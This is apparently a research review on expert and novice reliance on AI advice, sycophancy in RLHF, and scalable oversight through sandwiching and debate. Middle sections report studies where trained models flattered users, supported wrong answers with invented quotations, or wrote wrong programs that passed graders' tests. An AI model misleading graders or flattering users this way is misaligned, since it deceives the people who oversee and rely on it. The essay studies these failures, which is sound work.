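This study may not be a test of expertise. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors, and everyone had just completed a short lesson on effective praise. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39. Chen and colleagues suggest that scepticism or confidence in their own expertise led the tutors to override the AI. If so, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of feeling like an expert than about the effect of knowing more.

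### Dermatologists who kept their own mistakes

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience. The dermatologists judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, saw an AI system's answer, and could then revise their own. They knew the system was right about 80% of the time. The researchers had made it give the wrong answer for five randomly chosen images.

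When a dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist ended up with the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 decisions (10.0%). The dermatologists' overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, while the AI's accuracy was 79%.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, compared these results with those of an earlier experiment with the same structure, in which 244 non-experts assigned artworks to periods. The first two rows of the table cover only the five questions with wrong advice.

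| | Art task, non-experts | Skin lesions, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 30.6% | 10.0% |

Wrong advice lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by 7 points and the non-experts' by 17. But the dermatologists were also only a third as likely as the non-experts to correct a wrong answer after getting right advice. The tasks differed as well as the people, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise, and Liu treats it as descriptive. Within the art task, people who were better at resisting wrong advice tended to do worse on the questions where the advice was right (a correlation of −0.42), as would happen if some people resist all advice. The pattern was weaker among the dermatologists.

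The scoring probably makes the dermatologists look less discerning than they were. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and anything between 41 and 60 counted as wrong. If a lesion was malignant, moving from 65 to 55 after wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, but moving from 35 to 55 after right advice still counted as wrong. Küper and colleagues also measured how far people moved along the scale, and the dermatologists moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice.

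More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the AI slightly less. The AI improved accuracy very little, and by about the same amount for those with more than five years' experience as for their junior colleagues.

These figures are discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve sycophancy by building AI systems that disagree. The dermatologists kept 90% of their mistakes even though the system openly disagreed with them, compared with the 100% they would have kept if it had always agreed.

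### Forecasters who discounted everyone

Experts can be reluctant to take advice from people as well as from machines. Logg et al. (2019) compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 lay people on four questions. Two were about geopolitics, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The other two were about a person's weight, judged from a photograph, and whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016. Everyone received the same advice on each question, but some people believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a person.

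Lay people gave more weight to the algorithm than to the human adviser, while the professionals heavily discounted both. The professionals were about as accurate as lay people after human advice but less accurate after algorithmic advice, because lay people had used it more.

The accuracy result is based on only three forecasts, and the advice was poor for one of them. It put the chance of sanctions over a cyber attack at 12%, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline. Ignoring that forecast was the right decision, even if the professionals ignored it for the same reason they ignored the others. With different questions, the same habit might have reduced their accuracy more, or not at all.

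### Quiz players who took the advice

Experts sometimes accept AI advice readily. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in nine teams. On the bonus questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% for the initial answers to 81.7% for the final ones. Teams almost always stayed right if their initial answer was correct, and when it was wrong, they failed to adopt an available right answer only 3.9% of the time.

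One likely reason is that quiz players can tell when they don't know something. In about half of the cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in the one it had, and the team then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. A dermatologist looking at a lesion nearly always has an opinion, which may make it harder to notice when that opinion is a guess.

It is less clear whether better players used AI better. Gor and colleagues report that high-skill players were better calibrated, with a gap of 8% between their trust and the AI's reliability, compared with 22% for low-skill players, but they don't explain how they calculated the gap. Across whole teams, however, skill at the quiz did not predict skill at using AI. Strong teams tended to reject too much advice, weak teams tended to accept too much, and middling teams struck the best balance. The study had only nine teams, so neither finding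 is secure.

The teams did much worse when an AI system happened to share their mistake. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team missed the right answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). When neither system agreed with the team, it missed a right answer only 2.0% of the time. Some of this difference may come from the questions, because a wrong answer that both a team and an AI system give is probably a plausible one. Still, these experts often ignored a right answer they had been shown when one system agreed with their mistake, as a sycophantic system always would.

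### Does constant advice wear experts out?

Experts may also reject correct advice because evaluating it is tiring. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice on every decision. For the others, the AI abstained on two, displaying "No advice available". The "experts" were roughly the top 30% by self-rated financial skill.

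On the last two decisions, where everyone received advice, self-rated experts accepted it 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it had not. Everyone else accepted it slightly less often if the AI had sometimes abstained (68.1% against 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted advice. When their first choice was poor, experts who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those whose AI sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. This second group also reported less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that the lower effort accounts for only about two percentage points of the difference in acceptance.

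Actual accuracy on the task did not predict who responded this way, while self-rated skill did. As with the tutors, the important factor may be how expert people feel. However, the advice in this experiment was always right, so nobody had an error to catch. The self-rated experts might also have become more receptive to wrong advice. On two decisions, the constant adviser recommended a different option even if the person had already chosen an equally good one, which could annoy anyone. But a check found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later.

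### The break-even point

How much under-reliance matters depends on how good the AI system is. In an invented example, an expert accepts 90% of right advice and corrects 60% of wrong advice, while a novice accepts everything. Assume that whenever the expert rejects a right answer, they replace it with a wrong one. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, then:

Expert's final accuracy = 0.9*a* + 0.6(1 − *a*) = 0.6 + 0.3*a*

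Novice's final accuracy = *a*

The expert and the novice are equally accurate when 0.6 + 0.3*a* = *a*, so *a* is about 86%. The expert is more accurate below that point and the novice above it.

| Per 100 cases | AI right in 70 | AI right in 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: AI errors let through | 12 | 4 |
| Expert: right answers rejected | 7 | 9 |
| Expert: final accuracy | 81% | 87% |
| Novice: AI errors let through | 30 | 10 |
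| Novice: final accuracy | 70% | 90% |

The same calculation for the tutoring experiment gives a break-even point of about 57%. If acceptance rates stayed the same, the tutors would have been more accurate than the non-tutors only with an AI system that was wrong more than 43% of the time, which few people would use.

### What an uncaught error costs

Final accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. When the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, the novice makes 10 mistakes, all of them uncaught AI errors. The expert makes 13 mistakes, missing four AI errors and rejecting nine correct answers. Catching the other six errors is worth the nine wrong rejections if an uncaught error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer.

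In some jobs, the benefit of catching more errors clearly outweighs the harm of rejecting some correct advice. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* describes software that checks pills, where a false alarm causes a minor disruption but a miss can lead to a dispensing error. A pharmacist who wrongly doubts the software may lose a minute rechecking the bottle. If an uncaught error does 50 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the expert's mistakes in the example do 209 units of harm (4 × 50 + 9) and the novice's do 500.

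A novice can also be the safer overseer when rejecting correct advice would do serious harm. A dermatologist who overrules a correct warning of melanoma has made a serious error, and catching many of the AI's mistakes in other cases doesn't help that patient.

As AI systems improve, experts like the one in the example look worse on average accuracy even if their skill hasn't changed. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time. In 1,000 cases it makes ten errors, of which the expert catches six and the novice none. But the expert also rejects 99 right answers, so their final accuracy is 89.7% and the novice's is 99%. The expert still catches 60% of errors, and each catch prevents as much harm as before. But there are now far more right answers to reject by mistake, so an uncaught error has to do at least 16.5 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer for the expert to be worth having. Some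 errors in a hospital or a power station may well be that harmful, while the novice's approach is fine for restaurant recommendations.

An organisation can reduce the harm from a wrong rejection by not making it final. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently, and a second person decides when the two disagree. In their simulations, this was more accurate than ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

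Most of the gain came from accepting more right answers. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. People given AI advice switched to a right answer they had disagreed with about half as often. But when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people given advice rejected 80% of the wrong answers they had disagreed with. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid rare, serious errors might therefore prefer to give people AI advice, even though that method is less accurate on average.

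The AI system in this procedure never sees the first person's opinion, so it can't tailor its answer to match. But if the system and the first person independently make the same mistake, the case ends without a second person looking at it.

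## Can expert graders tell correct AI answers from merely convincing ones?

When people grading answers to train a language model approve a wrong one, the mistake can affect the answers all its users get, whereas a doctor who accepts one wrong AI diagnosis usually harms one patient. There is little direct evidence on how much better experts are than crowd workers at catching these errors, because most comparisons of the two groups have measured something other than correctness. On hard scientific questions, experts have also marked right answers wrong because their own solutions contained mistakes.

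### How a grader's mistake gets into training

In RLHF, a language model learns from a reward model's predictions of human ratings, not directly from the ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is right, whether a human grader approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, but it makes answers more accurate only if the graders could tell right answers from wrong ones and the reward model learned to do the same.

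Mistakes that many graders share do more harm than occasional slips, which other graders' judgements tend to cancel out. If most graders approve a well-written answer that repeats a popular myth, the reward model learns to score such answers highly.

Training also changes which errors are left to find. In an invented example, a model makes 20 errors in every 100 answers. Graders catch 80% of the ten obvious errors and 20% of the ten subtle ones, or 50% overall. If training removes errors in proportion to how often graders catch them, two obvious errors and eight subtle ones remain. The model is now wrong half as often, but the graders' catch rate has fallen to 32%. Expert graders should help because an error that is subtle to a novice may be obvious to them.

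### Raters who preferred the agreeable answer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether crowd workers preferred replies that agreed with the user. They studied HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how each feature affected the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply the workers chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the workers also tended to prefer truthful replies.

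The researchers then ran a more direct test with 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers saw a message from a user who believed one of the misconceptions and chose between a reply that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. They couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 had rated as more likely to be true.

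These crowd workers were reviewing replies to someone else, so they would share the user's misconception only by chance. People grading replies to their own mistaken questions might do worse. However, the agreeable replies were more persuasive than most, because Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with the misconception and kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

Claude 2's reward model, trained on both human and AI judgements, had similar weaknesses. It scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

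Sharma and colleagues also showed how such preferences affect a model's output. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception, and had the reward model pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have had to pick a sycophantic reply only about 25% of the time, so for roughly half of these misconceptions the reward model picked a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

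Rater preferences only partly explain sycophancy. Some forms of it increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training on internet text and example conversations must have contributed too.

A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak and depends on who is rating. It used an AI grader to score how far replies in three datasets agreed with the user. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of a test set. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

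| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Preferring an agreeable reply is reasonable when the user is right, and much of the overall preference comes from such cases. The worrying figure is the 23.4 points for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own prompts. These addressed overseers strongly preferred agreement even when their moral or interpersonal claims were invalid. This fits the idea that people judge a reply to their own mistake more kindly than an outsider would. But the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and models, so the comparison can't show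 that this is the reason.

### Users liked the GPT-4o update and some testers did not

The best-known case of user approval influencing a model's training is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

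Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, although none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

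These testers were experienced model designers, with expertise in how AI systems should behave, not in medicine or law. Some were more worried about the model's tone than about sycophancy, and none explicitly flagged it. But their vague unease was a better guide than the approval of the users the model was pleasing. OpenAI has since said it will block launches based on such judgements even when user tests look good.

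Graders in the next experiment approved many wrong answers, even though the experiment asked them whether each answer was correct and paid them more when they judged this correctly. This method should produce a better signal than thumbs ratings, which measure whether people like an answer.

### More convincing but no more accurate

Wen and colleagues measured how well people could grade the same models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. Graders had three minutes to check the passage and decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

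The graders had relevant experience. The 35 people who graded reading answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The ten who graded programs were computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. Nobody told the graders which answers came from the trained model.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after RLHF | All gradings wrong, before | All gradings wrong, after |
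|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The rate at which graders approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programs, although the models had barely become more accurate. After the first kind of training on reading questions, graders were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

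Reduced effort by the graders doesn't explain the change. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before RLHF) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that looked relevant. The earlier model also made up evidence, but some of it was nonsense, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. A careful reader could catch these mistakes without knowing the passage well. After training, graders had to check the evidence against the text, which is hard to do in three minutes.

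Something similar happened with the programs. Graders in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Its wrong programs were then harder to read and often passed every test graders wrote, whereas the earlier model's usually failed the first one. One wrong program passed all of the grader's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt at the same problem.

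Wen and colleagues did not compare graders of different ability. A competitive programmer might have known which unusual inputs to try, but the experiment can't show how much that would have helped.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Many people took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll give good reasons to doubt that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran it, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then looked through the code.

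The code had cut the reading passages to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly a tenth of their average length. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages and found that in about 86–88% of examples, the shortened one did not contain enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model couldn't recognise it either, because it received the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the passage. As a result, training could do little except make the arguments sound better.

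The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The critics suggest the token limit may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that graders struggled with.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then reran the reading task with general chatbot preferences as the reward. They gave both models the full passage, used the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a steady 50% or so in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but left text out of the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage. Even then, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, although it had fallen when they reran the original code. The original result therefore depended on the missing text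 and also on the older model or other details.

Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic because human graders often can't check everything either, which is true of some grading. But the paper did not mention that the passages had been shortened, and a developer who noticed that a model was answering questions about a text without being given most of it would normally fix the problem.

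The critique does not undermine the finding that graders approved more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever made those answers persuasive. It does cast doubt on whether a sensible RLHF setup would produce such models. The critics corrected only one of the three setups, and not the programming one. They also did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how often graders would have approved the 28% of answers that were still wrong. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to catch, as in the invented example.

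The flawed reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only how an answer sounded, like a grader who knows nothing about the subject. In another test, Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, and the resulting model misled graders far less often when it was wrong. This result and the corrected run suggest that graders who can check the substance of an answer would produce better models, though neither experiment varied what the human graders knew.

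### Specialists and crowd workers

Lay people seem to find correctness the hardest part of an answer to grade. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), non-experts who rated answers from health chatbots found accuracy difficult to assess, even when the researchers asked only for a general impression. They were more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. If a developer asks such graders for one overall score, that score may mostly reflect how well the answer reads. Wen and colleagues cite work by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo as evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive.

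Crowd workers also disagree a lot with one another. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated 900 AI replies on how well each reply supported the user's ability to make their own choices. Individual workers' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 with the workers' average score. When o3 and the workers disagreed, the researchers tended to agree with o3, and suggested that the workers may have lacked subject knowledge or time.

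*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares expert and crowd-worker ratings of how well people responded to someone's troubles. In 48% of the responses that a typical expert considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. One worker gave the highest score for exploring the other person's feelings to a response that experts rated very differently. The 48% figure overstates how much the crowd differed from the experts, since a single unusual rating was enough to count. The ratings also can't be checked against a correct answer, so they show that the groups judged differently, not that the experts caught more errors.

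Expert preferences can be just as hard to interpret. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), most of the 13 experts preferred one set of AI-written survey items to a version that an AI system had pretested, while members of the public had mixed views. Either group could have been right about which items would work better.

Experts don't always agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a test in which five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair chose the same report only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, but with only 50 human judgements, the true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The experts were judging quality, where disagreement can be legitimate, but a reward model trained on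 one expert's choices would have learned a lot of that expert's personal taste.

Experts who know a subject don't necessarily check everything. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers evaluated a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. All of them compared its output with the papers, which few crowd workers would have the knowledge to do well. But only one deliberately checked whether the citations were correct. The others found wrong citations by accident, if at all. In terms of the three steps to a catch, their k was high for the content of an answer and low for its references.

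None of these studies compared how often specialists and crowd workers approved factually wrong AI answers. The earlier experiments with clinicians and students come closer to that comparison, and they suggest that specialists would approve fewer wrong answers but still a substantial share of them.

#### Replacing graders with AI judges

Experts are expensive, so developers increasingly use AI judges for some grading. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) suggests that this would lose information in medicine. Clinical specialists and AI judges saw the same pairs of answers to clinicians' questions. They generally agreed on which AI tool was best but ranked the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists' ratings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, and about −0.07 for several AI judges combined. The AI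 judges also tended to report decisive wins more often than the specialists did.

AI judges can reward sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They then trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values had made inappropriate agreement about three percentage points more common. This effect was modest even though they had chosen values likely to cause it. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

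### When the experts' own answer is wrong

So far, a wrong answer has meant one that disagrees with the researchers' answer key. Experts usually write these keys, and they can be wrong on difficult questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day without AI, and few physicists could attempt problems outside their own area. Each problem had a numerical answer that was hard to guess, and the researchers automatically checked the AI systems' answers against it.

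*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have solved nearly 90% of 50 problems. The researchers gave the model the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked where it had gone wrong. Its replies instead identified subtle errors in the human solutions. After the corrections, its score was 49 out of 50, so only one of the five or six answers originally marked wrong using the answer key was actually wrong.

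The researchers' question assumed that Astra had made a mistake, and it came with an expert's solution, so a sycophantic model could easily have apologised and accepted the solution. The errors might then have stayed in the key. Because the model's replies identified specific errors, the physicists did not have to search for them and only had to check whether the objections were correct. (Researchers have also tested AI critiques and debates as a way of helping less expert graders.)

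Andreas Karch, a contributor who had supplied a wrong answer, now has Astra check his old papers for mistakes, about one paper a day. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he told Kagan-Kans. Not every comment will identify a real error, but Karch is the person best placed to judge, and he had missed at least one mistake in his own work.

Other experts have found similar problems in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a widely used benchmark of expert-level academic questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 98 HLE questions in their own fields for which GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong on every attempt. They attributed the wrong marks to flawed questions or answer keys in 86 cases, to grading mistakes in four and to the model's own errors in only eight. Removing the flawed questions left 116 of the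 original 202 and raised the model's average score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

Chemistry and biology seem to have the same problem. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version of the benchmark, cites a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse. According to the audit's title, about 30% of the benchmark's answers in those subjects are likely wrong.

Some right answers were rejected for reasons that had nothing to do with expertise. On another benchmark, the answer key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18, where P is a weight. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, but the automatic grader gave it no credit. Any physics student could have corrected that, whereas finding a missing assumption in a condensed matter question takes someone who knows the field.

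The physicists in the HLE audit examined only questions that the model had apparently failed, so they missed any mistake shared by the model and the answer key, because those answers were marked correct. TheoPhysEval could contain shared mistakes too, because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems. The HLE auditors could also see the model's responses, and a convincing but wrong derivation might have led some of them to blame the key. Ansari and colleagues had them assess the question and the key first, which should have reduced this risk.

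Experts find many of their own errors when they have to recheck their work. The mathematicians who contributed to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to write out a full solution to each question, even though neither the AI models nor the other contributors would see it. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake and led to a corrected answer. Many contributors also revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies. An organisation that relies on expert graders could have them work through a sample of answers from the beginning and recheck their own solution whenever a strong model gives a different answer.

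Rechecking matters most when the answer key is also used for training. A model rewarded for matching a faulty key gets credit for repeating the expert's mistake and loses credit for being right. One bad answer among thousands would have little effect, but if the experts in a field share a misconception, their keys will contain it repeatedly. The model could then learn the misconception the same way it learns to flatter crowd workers, and an expert who later checked its answers would see nothing wrong with them.

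## Can AI assistance help non-experts catch errors that experts would catch?

Experts are scarce, and their own answer keys contain mistakes. Researchers in scalable oversight therefore want to know whether people can judge answers in an unfamiliar subject with help from an AI system. In an early experiment, chatting with a model closed a little over half the gap between non-experts and experts. In later experiments, two AI systems argued in front of a non-expert. The debates helped people keep right answers but corrected fewer than half of those who started with a wrong one.

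### Sandwiching a model between two groups of people

A method for overseeing a model that knows more than its overseers is hard to test, because somebody has to know whether the overseers got it right. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task, such as giving medical advice, at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less able group tries to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts. Once that group is satisfied, the experts check the result. If it falls short, the researchers change the method and try again. The aim is a method that works the first time, so that people could still use it when no expert is better than the model.

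A comment on Cotra's post argued that the ban on expert help must also cover data from experts, and Cotra agreed. The commenter estimated an 80% chance that nobody would find a general solution without a major conceptual advance, and compared the problem to drawing up a contract. A business owner who knows what the contract is for and a lawyer who knows the law will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows both.

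*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first test. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other answered questions about a story of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The study used existing answer keys in place of experts.

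| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap between individuals and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. People working with the model also beat the model alone, so they must have rejected or corrected some of its mistakes. The expert score for the exam questions is an estimate of how a committee of specialists would score.

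Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five people in each group because that person scored too well alone (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but excluding these participants means the experiment can't show whether the chatbot would have helped or misled people who already knew a lot. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers usually can't do.

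With the model, participants' average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, but their accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. When the four participants' combined vote was as confident as the scale allowed, it was still wrong 19% of the time on exam questions and 12% of the time on story questions. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw people accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

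The chatbot was sycophantic at times too. It readily accepted corrections, which helped when participants were right, but it also went along with their misunderstandings. Some participants guarded against being misled by asking for individual facts and definitions before showing the chatbot the whole question, or by restarting the conversation and asking again. One said that asking for facts first "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

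### How a debate could expose an error

Participants in that experiment had to think of their own questions. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI system instead looks for weaknesses in the first system's answer. The two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either picks the winner.

In the debugging case, one system would argue that the random forest is too simple and the other that it is too complex. The second could tell the student to compare the training score with the test score. That would give the student a specific check they might never have thought of, and the first system would have to explain away the gap between the scores. In the three-step formula, the opponent raises k by showing the overseer where to look. It also supplies a disagreement, which a sycophantic answer never does.

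If the systems are also trained to win, they should learn to avoid claims that an opponent can easily refute. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. A student who doesn't know what a gap between the two scores means may not be able to tell which of two confident explanations is right.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer the researchers assigned, which is correct half the time. The judge can question the system but hears from nobody else. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of the dishonest behaviour that RLHF can produce, and they give sycophancy as an early example of that behaviour. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much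 the same position as the judge.

Consultancy only roughly approximates a sycophantic chatbot. Unlike consultants, most chatbots are right more than half the time on ordinary questions. Researchers also assign the consultant's answer without regard to what the judge thinks, so the consultant supports the judge's mistakes only by chance.

### Judges who could not read the story

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters and judges were all human, and many of them belonged to a university debating team. The debaters had read a science fiction story, while the judges saw only the short quotations the debaters chose. Judges picked the right answer to a question about the story 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. About half the errors in consultancy came from the consultant hiding the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants,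 debate had no advantage.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported better results from AI debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. The debate result is close to the 89% that people had scored on hard questions of this kind when they could read the stories. In tests with AI judges, choosing more persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, as the theory of debate predicts.

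In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy on nine kinds of question, including mathematics, logic and science, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but this is a low bar because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and even then the judge did better by reading the article. On the other questions, debate helped a little or not at all.

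Debate has worked best when the judge lacked access to a text rather than the skill to understand it. A judge can immediately understand a quotation from a hidden story. A novice looking at a mammogram has all the evidence but lacks the training to interpret it. An opposing debater could point to a suspicious area, but the novice would still have to decide whether it was a tumour.

The hidden stories also left almost no room for sycophancy, because judges who hadn't read a story had no mistaken belief about it for a consultant to agree with. In 91% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

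### Did debate correct people who started out wrong?

Two newer studies recorded what people believed before they received AI assistance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed judgements from 507 non-experts across five experiments. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. For example, they chose whether the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights or had paid for research and concluded that such flights were not viable. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

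The system defending the false statement could sound reasonable. In the supersonic debate, one side described Concorde and the American ban, while the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who had never heard of Concorde would have struggled to tell which side had invented its facts.

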